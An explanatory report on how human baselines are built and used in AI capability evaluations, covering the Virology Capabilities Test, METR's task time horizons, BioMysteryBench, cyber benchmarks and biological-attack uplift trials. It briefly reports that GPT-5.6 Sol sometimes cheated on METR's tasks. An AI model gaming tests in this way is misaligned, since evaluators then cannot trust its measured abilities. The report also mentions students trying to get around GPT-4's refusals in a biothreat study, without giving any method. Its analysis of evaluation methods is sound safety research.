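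A group of virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. The best AI model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

### How virologists came to score 22.1%

The test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, built the test with the Center for AI Safety. The test covers methods that could be used for medical research or to cause harm, but leaves out material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

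SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team recruited question writers by email and at a large virology conference. An "expert" needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. The 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own work, and other experts reviewed and edited each one without knowing who had written it. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the benchmark's side, counts 57 experts, perhaps because some people's questions did not survive the review.)

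SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search. This probably lowered the experts' average score, since questions that non-experts can look up are usually easy for experts. SecureBio does not describe a similar filter for questions that AI models found easy. Funke and colleagues had warned about this kind of imbalance in vision tests.

For the human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which areas they knew best and gave each one a matching subset of the questions. The virologists had internet access, according to eWeek. AI Frontiers reports that none of them received a question they had helped to write or review. This suggests that some of them had also worked on the test, as three of the five ImageNet labelers had in 2020.

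SecureBio's announcement does not give the number of baseline participants, but the published percentiles narrow the possibilities. SecureBio and AI Frontiers reported that various models outperformed 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the experts. If these are rounded shares of a single group, the smallest group that fits all six has 36 people, and the next smallest has 64 (this report's calculation). This inference is uncertain because AI Frontiers gives 95% for o3, while SecureBio gives 94%.

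The percentiles also show that the experts varied a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole test and ranked in the 75th percentile, so roughly a quarter of the experts did at least as well on their own questions. By this reference's own rough calculation, if there were 36 experts and their scores followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the average score of such experts would run from about 16% to 28%. This interval is wide, but o3's score is so far above it that chance in the choice of virologists cannot explain the lead.

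The two main scores come from different sets of questions, since the experts answered only questions in their own fields and o3 answered every question. This should favor the experts. SecureBio also made a better comparison by scoring o3 on each expert's own subset, and o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

### Why experts score badly on experts' questions

The scoring rule partly explains the experts' low scores. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, a participant has to select all of the correct answers to get any credit. Suppose a question lists five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. By the same reasoning, o3's 43.8% would correspond to judging about 85% of statements correctly (both figures are this report's own calculations for an invented question).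 Real statements are related to one another, so the true percentages would differ, but a participant can still judge most statements correctly and get most questions wrong. ImageNet's top-5 rule raised scores instead, because it counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses matched the label.

Virologists also specialize narrowly, so someone who knows a group of methods well may never have used the variation a question covers. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recalls taking failed experiments to several colleagues, some of whom had spent up to 20 years on versions of one technique. The nearest ImageNet equivalent is Karpathy's trouble with dog breeds. His other main problem, overlooking a category on the list, can't arise when the possible answers are printed under the question.

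The reference labels are another cause, because each is the solution that a few virologists agreed on, and a participant with an unusual but workable solution gets no credit. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying the consensus, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it, probably because the text they learned from contains so much of it. Like CheXNet, a model may do well by giving the profession's most typical answer. A group of virologists who discussed each question might score much higher than 22.1% for the same reason.

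Some of the agreed answers may also be wrong. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and said this had led it to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Wrong labels on ImageNet also seemed rare until reviewers compared each label with the alternatives.

Too little time could also have lowered the scores, a general risk that McCaslin and colleagues warn about. SecureBio's announcement doesn't give a time limit or mention practice questions, so readers can't judge how much this mattered. The ImageNet annotators, by contrast, had practiced and could take their time.

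The all-or-nothing rule lowers scores for both experts and AI models, although it can turn a modest difference in knowledge into a two-to-one ratio in scores. Narrow specialties and consensus answers are more likely to explain why the models are ahead, because models are trained on text about every specialty, while a virologist works in only a few.

### Newer models against the same baseline

Developers have kept using the 22.1% expert average as models improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, treats a model's result on the test as notable if it reaches "the average score achieved by expert baseliners (0.221)". Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574, 2.6 times that average. The card refers readers to earlier system cards for details of the test. In the table, the dates in brackets refer to model versions.

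| Participant | Score | Share of experts outperformed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% | | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 48.3% | not given | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |
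| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | about 54% | 100% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55% | not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 57.4% | not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 58% | not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 59% | not given | Anthropic |

The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test was published, so the expert average never gave advance warning. Anthropic was still using the expert average in September 2026, when its newest models scored more than twice as high and the comparison could no longer distinguish between them.

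Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Before the September results, Anthropic updated the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 with the old version to 0.55 with the new one, while Claude Mythos 5's went from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider such changes meaningful, and they are much smaller than the models' lead over the virologists.

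SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did the same on this test and three others. Beating every expert is harder than beating their average, partly because an expert who answers only a few questions can get a very high score by luck. This seems to have happened on World Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, where GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered just two questions in their own field.

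AI models can leave out questions too, by refusing to answer. On a related SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. SecureBio excludes refusals when calculating such scores and marks the scores clearly. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but the few questions Claude Opus 4 answered may be easier than the rest.

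### Experts at 79% and experts at 22%

The virologists' average is low even for tests of this kind. AI Frontiers lists expert averages for three other biology benchmarks, beside the best AI scores it had found by April 2025:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Expert average | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Problems with common laboratory procedures | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| WMDP | Concepts relevant to weapons of mass destruction | 60% | about 87% (o1) |
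| BioLP-bench | Harder problems with laboratory procedures | 38% | 34% (o4-mini) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in virology | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) |

In the same month, o3 scored about the same as experts on ProtocolQA and twice as high on the virology test. A developer could have described it as "expert-level" or "far beyond experts" depending on the benchmark. The experts' average scores mostly reflect how hard the questions were and how strictly the tests were scored. They do not show that virologists are weaker than other biologists, because different people took each test under different conditions.

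The expert average can also change with the format of the test. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about biological research that Laurent, Janizek and colleagues released in 2024. OpenAI has compared its models with an expert baseline of 54% on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, while the baseline for the multiple-choice version is 79%. The format is probably one reason for the difference, because a list of answers lets people guess and reminds them of possibilities. The baselines also come from different groups of experts, so differences between the groups may explain some of the 25-point gap.

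*LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared AI models with experts across eight biology benchmarks. It found that the best models had matched or passed expert scores on several of the harder ones, including tests of virology, genetics and cloning. On some easier benchmarks, scores had leveled off well below 100%, which Justen took as a sign of errors in the questions or their official answers. ImageNet's reviewers had spent years correcting the same problem. Because models did well on several benchmarks, their lead is unlikely to come only from some peculiarity of the virology test. The tests still share weaknesses, such as comparing a model trained on the whole literature with individual specialists.

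Anthropic's system cards give more detail about the 57 people who did the biological sequence design task. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies, has tested them since 2018. It told them to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, and the models had a similar budget. When Anthropic later gave models 24 hours and eight earlier attempts to learn from, it said the results were not comparable with the human scores and left those scores out. The group is also hard to treat as a single baseline, because participants in 2018 had much less capable software than recent ones.

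### Five experts counted as one

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes BioMysteryBench as a test of bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with software. It is a general science test, not a dangerous-capability evaluation. A typical question gives the participant genetic data from a patient and asks which virus the patient had. A separate laboratory test has already confirmed the answer, and the question's writer had to show that the data contained the information needed to find it. Like the biopsies in the skin cancer study, these reference labels do not rely on a consensus among scientists, so a participant can be right even if most experts would disagree.

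Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts and called it "human-solvable" if at least one of them got it right. Of the final 99 questions, 76 met this standard. No expert had solved the other 23, or four more questions that Anthropic removed after further checks showed they were faulty. Faulty questions therefore explain about one in seven of the 27 cases in which every expert failed (this reference's own calculation).

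The panel's score of 76 counts every question that at least one member solved. Russakovsky and colleagues had used the same rule for their "optimistic" human. The score is a poor measure of how a typical member did, and Anthropic's article does not give individual scores. If five experts tried every question, their average score could be anywhere from 15%, if exactly one expert solved each of the 76, to 77%, if all five solved the same 76 (both figures are this reference's own calculations).

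The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, was right on 82.6% of attempts at the human-solvable questions and 29.6% of attempts at the others, according to The Decoder. By this report's calculations, it averaged about 70% over all 99 questions, compared with 77% for the panel. Anthropic concluded that current models perform on par with human experts, and that the latest ones outperform panels of five on some of the hard questions. The second claim is true, but Anthropic put a question in the hard set only because the panel had failed on it, so any model that solved even one would beat the panel there.

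A sixth expert might have solved some of the 23 questions, which would have moved them into the other set. The Decoder notes that a larger or differently chosen panel could have done better. Anthropic says it cannot be sure whether the questions that neither people nor models have solved are impossible or only extremely hard.

Each model tried every question five times, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview itself analyze how consistent the results were. On the human-solvable set, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to solve a question nearly every time or not at all. Of the questions it solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. On the hard set, it solved only 44% of such questions at least four times, and another 44% only once or twice.

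By this reference's own calculation, the published percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine of the 23 hard questions at least once. It solved four of these reliably, one in three of five attempts, and four in only one or two. Its average accuracy on the hard set was 23.5%, but it would score nine out of 23, or 39%, under the rule Anthropic applied to the panel, which counts a question as solved after one success. A fair comparison has to apply the same rule to a model's five attempts as to five people's answers.

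The four reliable solutions are good evidence that the model could do something the panel could not. The analysis describes many of the others as lucky paths that the model could not consistently find again. These solutions might still be useful to a scientist who can check them, but a user who asks once would usually get a wrong answer. The experts answered each question only once, so their consistency can't be measured in the same way, and some of the 76 human successes may also have been lucky.

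### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

AI Frontiers defends expert scores as a reference point for danger, arguing that a trained virologist already has enough skill to cause serious harm, so a model that matches one should count as a concern. It objects that some companies were setting thresholds so high that real virologists would appear harmless. It also argues that the number of people with access matters. It estimates that a few hundred virologists come from the top programs, while hundreds of millions of people can use an AI model.

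This is a good argument against waiting for a model to exceed the world's best specialist. Its weak step is the inference that a model with a virologist's score has a virologist's ability. A virologist who scores 22% has also spent years handling cells and noticing when something looks wrong, and the test does not measure those skills. In people, knowledge and practical ability usually go together because both come from the same training. A model acquires the knowledge without the laboratory experience, so the same score does not imply the same practical ability.

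SecureBio answers part of this objection. It chose questions about problems that virologists think people are most likely to fail to solve without experienced guidance, and it argues that tutorials and AI models can help a beginner get far enough to need that guidance. But it acknowledges that describing a detailed problem takes some expertise, and that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is.

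Other findings from the same developers and evaluators suggest that a model can answer test questions well and still fall short in practical work. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had outscored every expert on their knowledge tests, still needed human input because of limits in its judgment and perspective. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave overly optimistic plans, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. This is a particular problem for novices, who have the most to gain from a model's knowledge but are the least able to notice its mistakes. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), novices with AI models did not do significantly better overall than those without.

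Anthropic treats its automated biology tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging risk, and combines them with reports from experts and non-experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. A low score would still suggest low risk, because a model that cannot identify what went wrong in an experiment is unlikely to guide anyone through one. Current models can identify such errors, so their test scores no longer rule out the possibility that they could give serious help. Only tests of people using the models on longer tasks can show how much they help.

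## 2024 to 2026: human working time as the yardstick for software and cyber tasks

In software and cybersecurity, evaluators can give an AI model a whole task, such as repairing a program or breaking into a test system, and often let a computer check the result. The human baseline is usually the time skilled people take to finish the task. If they take about four hours, evaluators call it a four-hour task, however quickly a model does it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

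Human working time puts everything from a quick web search to a project of several days on one scale, and most readers know what four hours of work means. METR has used this scale since 2025 to chart AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart encouraged calls to slow down AI development. Every point on the chart depends on how long a fairly small group of professionals needed for a set of test tasks.

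### The people METR timed

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues combined two existing METR benchmarks, RE-Bench (2024) and HCAST (2025), with SWAA, which they wrote to cover very short tasks.

| Task set | Tasks | Baseline participants | Instructions | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST: software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | 97 | Contractors | Reach a target score, with a bonus for speed | 1 minute to 30 hours |
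| RE-Bench: machine-learning research | 7 | Contractors from the same pool | Get the best score possible in 8 hours | Fixed at 8 hours |
| SWAA: single steps, such as choosing the right file | 66 | METR employees | Answer one short question | 1 to 30 seconds |

The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had not worked on their particular tasks before. They used the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants.

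People made over 800 attempts and worked for a total of 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded. An appendix gives about 460 attempts for HCAST, also with 286 successes. On the very short SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. The researchers had no usable human time for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated it.

The "eight hours" of a RE-Bench task is a time limit, not the time people needed to finish. METR measured the scores people reached within it, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These participants could use AI tools, which may have raised the score a model has to reach. On HCAST, METR discarded attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools. An hour of human work therefore means something slightly different in each set.

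METR also watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Even on tasks that needed little background, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to use a standard networking technique.

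### From working times to a time horizon

METR combines the successful times for each task with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* times together and takes the *n*th root. People's times vary roughly by multiples, with a few very slow attempts, and the geometric mean predicts the models' results better than an ordinary average does. METR then runs each model on each task several times (about eight in the original study and six now) and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Kwa and colleagues write the curve with logarithms, but it is equivalent to

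*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each model. A larger β makes the chance of success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has a predicted chance of success of 80% on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. A technical note by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). The models in the 2025 study had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

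A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time doesn't capture much of what makes a task hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that a standard statistical model based only on human time would predict.

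Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time is a weak guide to AI difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are barely harder for models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's recordings suggest a possible reason. If people spend much of a ten-minute task reading the instructions, the task's length depends partly on how it is written. Nguyen and Fithian did not test this explanation.

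### Dropping the attempts that failed

METR leaves unsuccessful human attempts out of the average. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after eight. Only the first two times count toward the average.

Successes only: √(2 × 4) = 2.8 hours

Failure counted as eight hours: ∛(2 × 4 × 8) = 4.0 hours

The task is 41% longer by the second rule, and even 4.0 hours may be too short. If the third person would have finished after 16 hours, the average would be 5.0 hours. But counting every failure at its stopping time would also be a bad rule. If the third person had given up after one hour, the average would fall to 2.0 hours, as if the failure were evidence that the task was easy. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who leave a trial early, and they treat the time until a patient left as a minimum. That would work here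 for people who would have succeeded eventually, but some of METR's participants may have lacked the knowledge to finish at all.

Kwa and colleagues used only successful attempts, partly because they could not afford enough attempts to estimate how the chance of success rises with time. They also thought that many failures had causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a poor match between the person and the task. The pay scheme contributed to these failures, because a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing quickly and starting another task.

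These are good reasons not to take the failures at face value, but leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and so makes models look less capable. They expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and found horizons 28 to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress on these tasks is more certain than the horizon of any one model.

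METR counts a model's failed runs against it, but bases a task's length on the people who finished it. "A four-hour task" took those people about four hours, and many others with similar qualifications did not finish. ImageNet's published baseline was similarly selective, since it left out Karpathy's less accurate colleagues. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method used for models to the human participants, the people had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR would have paid them for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, so o3's longer horizon of 110 minutes may not mean that it had already overtaken skilled professionals.

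### Outsiders and maintainers

How long a programming task takes also depends heavily on whether the person already knows the code. METR tested this on real problems from one of its own software projects, comparing its contractors with the staff who regularly maintain the code. The maintainers graded all the solutions by the standards of their normal work, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade |
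|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one contractor's solution would have needed changes before the maintainers could use it. Four problems are too few to give a precise ratio, but the gap is too large to ignore. At these ratios, a job that takes an outsider two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes (this report's calculation).

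The models' results fitted the contractors' times fairly well but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Problem 11 required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, but the three models did not complete it once in 30 runs. Contractors often had to look up a tool or a statistical technique, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real project.

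People who are new to a project's code do worse because they don't know the material, much like the less practiced ImageNet annotator, who often failed to remember categories from the list of 1,000. In both cases, the machine looks better by comparison. The ImageNet programs, though, had learned the whole list in training, while METR's models were as new to the code as the contractors were. Comparing the models with outsiders is therefore fair, as long as the result isn't read as a comparison with experienced staff. METR could let people get to know a project before timing them, much as ImageNet's annotators practiced first, but then the "two hours" would leave out the time they had spent learning.

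METR designed most of its timed tasks to need little background, so the gap on those tasks should be smaller. On its website, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. It also warns that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job. This error and the one from dropped failures skew the times in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

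Ordinary work is also messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that make real work harder, such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. The average task had 3.2 of them, while they thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. A model that can do four-hour test tasks may therefore fail at much of what an employee does in four hours.

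### Tasks too long to time

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, which take many hours of human work to time. Four attempts at a 100-hour task would take 400 hours, so timing six such tasks would take almost as much human work as the whole 2025 study (this reference's own calculation). Some of those attempts would also fail. METR has increasingly relied on estimates instead of timed attempts.

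METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all tasks in the collection use an expert's estimate of the human time instead of a measured average. The figure for the original study was about 12% (this reference's calculation).

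A horizon is reliable only if the collection has plenty of tasks near that length and the model fails some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in the January version, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12. METR computes such intervals by resampling the tasks and the model's runs, so they don't account for errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that adding the uncertainty in those times made the intervals 14% wider, assuming the errors mostly average out. But if METR had by chance hired people who were consistently fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

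In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By the summer, a leading model's result could depend almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on its tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. No one had timed people on tasks close to 270 hours long.

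METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had written that extending the method beyond 30 hours seemed difficult. They saw no reason to assume the relationship between human time and AI difficulty would stay the same for longer tasks.

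The update also includes open-ended tasks that software can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks need human judges as well as human completion times, so their results are harder to place on a scale of hours.

### How far an estimate can be from the measured time

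Kwa and colleagues compared estimates with measured times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Its creators had asked people to estimate how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR gave four of the problems marked "less than 15 minutes" to its contractors, who took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 33 minutes, but METR had assigned the group a value of about 4 minutes. Two problems marked "one to four hours" took two to three hours each, as estimated.

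Part of the gap on the easy problems arose because the contractors had not spent a few hours getting familiar with the code beforehand. The gap had a large effect on the apparent speed of progress. The estimates were furthest off on the easy problems, which matter most for weaker models, so they shortened those models' horizons the most and made progress look faster. If every estimate had been too short by the same factor, the doubling time would have stayed the same. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024.

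Errors in the time estimates for METR's longest tasks could distort the recent trend in the same way. Overestimates would make progress since 2025 look faster than it was, and underestimates would make it look slower. METR bases such estimates partly on similar tasks that people have completed and partly on trial runs under looser conditions. These estimates are better than guesses, but a single estimate doesn't show how much people's times vary or how many people would fail.

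### Competition times and expert estimates in cybersecurity

HCAST includes some cybersecurity tasks with measured human times. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark built from hacking competitions, instead uses first-solve times, meaning how long the fastest team in the competition took to solve each challenge. These times come from motivated people, and the evaluators don't have to pay anyone. But they cover only the fastest team, whereas METR averages the times of everyone who finished.

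First-solve time also depends on how many teams took part. Suppose a typical team needs four hours for a challenge, and about two-thirds of teams need between two and eight. The fastest of ten teams would typically finish in about 83 minutes, and the fastest of 100 in about 42 minutes (this reference's own calculation, assuming lognormally distributed times). A model that solved this equally hard challenge would get credit for about half as much human time in the larger competition. The clock can also run while a team sleeps or works on another challenge, and several members may work at once. A first-solve time of one hour could therefore represent much more or much less than one hour of one person's work.

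The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simulated computer networks that they must work through. The human times for these exercises are experts' estimates of the hours a specialist would need. Estimates are practical for such long exercises, but they can easily leave out the dead ends and mistakes that would slow down a real attempt. They also don't show whether most specialists would finish. If a model completes an exercise estimated at, say, 20 hours, the result shows what it can do on that network but is weaker evidence that it has matched 20 hours of a specialist's work.

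Some evaluations include no human working times. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes one called FrontierCyber, in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
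| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The labels separated the elite challenges from the rest but did not correctly order the other groups for these models. The predictions may have been wrong, or difficulty may differ between models and people. Timing skilled people on a sample of the challenges would help distinguish these explanations.

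*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times from how well AI models do on each task, which avoids the need for a new human study for every benchmark. This could fill gaps where people have already been timed on similar tasks. It is riskier for new kinds of work, because the prediction depends on tasks that are hard for models also taking people a long time. Such a method would have overestimated the human time for Problem 11 in METR's project, which every model failed and a maintainer finished in under five minutes.

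## 2024 to 2026: trials that compare people with and without AI

Working times and expert scores measure people and AI models separately. Someone planning a biological attack would probably use a model alongside the internet, and the danger depends on how much the model adds. Researchers can measure this uplift directly in trials with a control arm.

Five studies of this kind, published between January 2024 and February 2026, had results ranging from a slight loss with AI to a large gain. Most had too few participants to distinguish a modest gain from none. The studies also tested quite different abilities, from writing a plan to keeping cells alive in a laboratory.

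### Plans and answers on paper

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research organization RAND in which teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each one to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed AI models from the summer of 2023. Each team member could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, somebody with biology experience and somebody who knew language models, so the 12 teams were neither novices nor specialists in biological weapons.

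Eight judges, half of them experts in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met for two days to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a plan that scored very low on one could not score high overall.

Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without AI averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Teams using one model did slightly better than the teams without AI, and teams using the other did slightly worse. The judges considered none of the plans satisfactory.

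The control arm had only four teams, whose scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. Based on the published scores, the 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of about 1.4 points. The interval and the detectable gain are this reference's own calculations.

RAND also added three teams outside the main comparison, all with AI. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team skilled at getting language models to answer scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 teams, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to careful reading of the scientific literature rather than the AI. They concluded that a team's members mattered more than its access to a model. The 5.24 is probably somewhat inflated, because the team finished late and its plan missed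 the judges' discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger and much shorter trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five written tasks about stages of creating a biological threat. They had five hours but typically needed about three. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers for accuracy on a 10-point scale.

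With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant and described the uplift as at most mild.

The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 may therefore come from the models as much as from the people, and it does not establish that experts gain more from AI than students do. Refusals also affected RAND's teams. Most of the teams with one of the two models complained that it would not help and went back to searching the internet.

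### What "not significant" meant

OpenAI ran a separate significance test for each task, measure and group. Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual 5% level, for example, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one if there are no real effects. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result would have to meet a 0.5% threshold.

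In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done so. He wrote that the correction protects against testing many hypotheses and reporting whichever one happens to succeed, but that this study had one obvious question from the start, whether AI makes people more accurate. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, while five coin tosses would all come up heads only once in 32 tries.

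Marcus's main objection is good, although the result would be more convincing if OpenAI had committed to a single test before seeing the data. His coin-toss argument is weaker, because the same people did all five tasks. If chance had put a few of the better biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised all five scores. Marcus also pointed to one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favor about 17% of the time (this reference's calculation).

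Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND and OpenAI had probably overstated their conclusions. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, although it had tested only planning. He also noted that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants, and he criticized OpenAI's scoring rule. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, and could end up with about the same score as someone who knew nothing.

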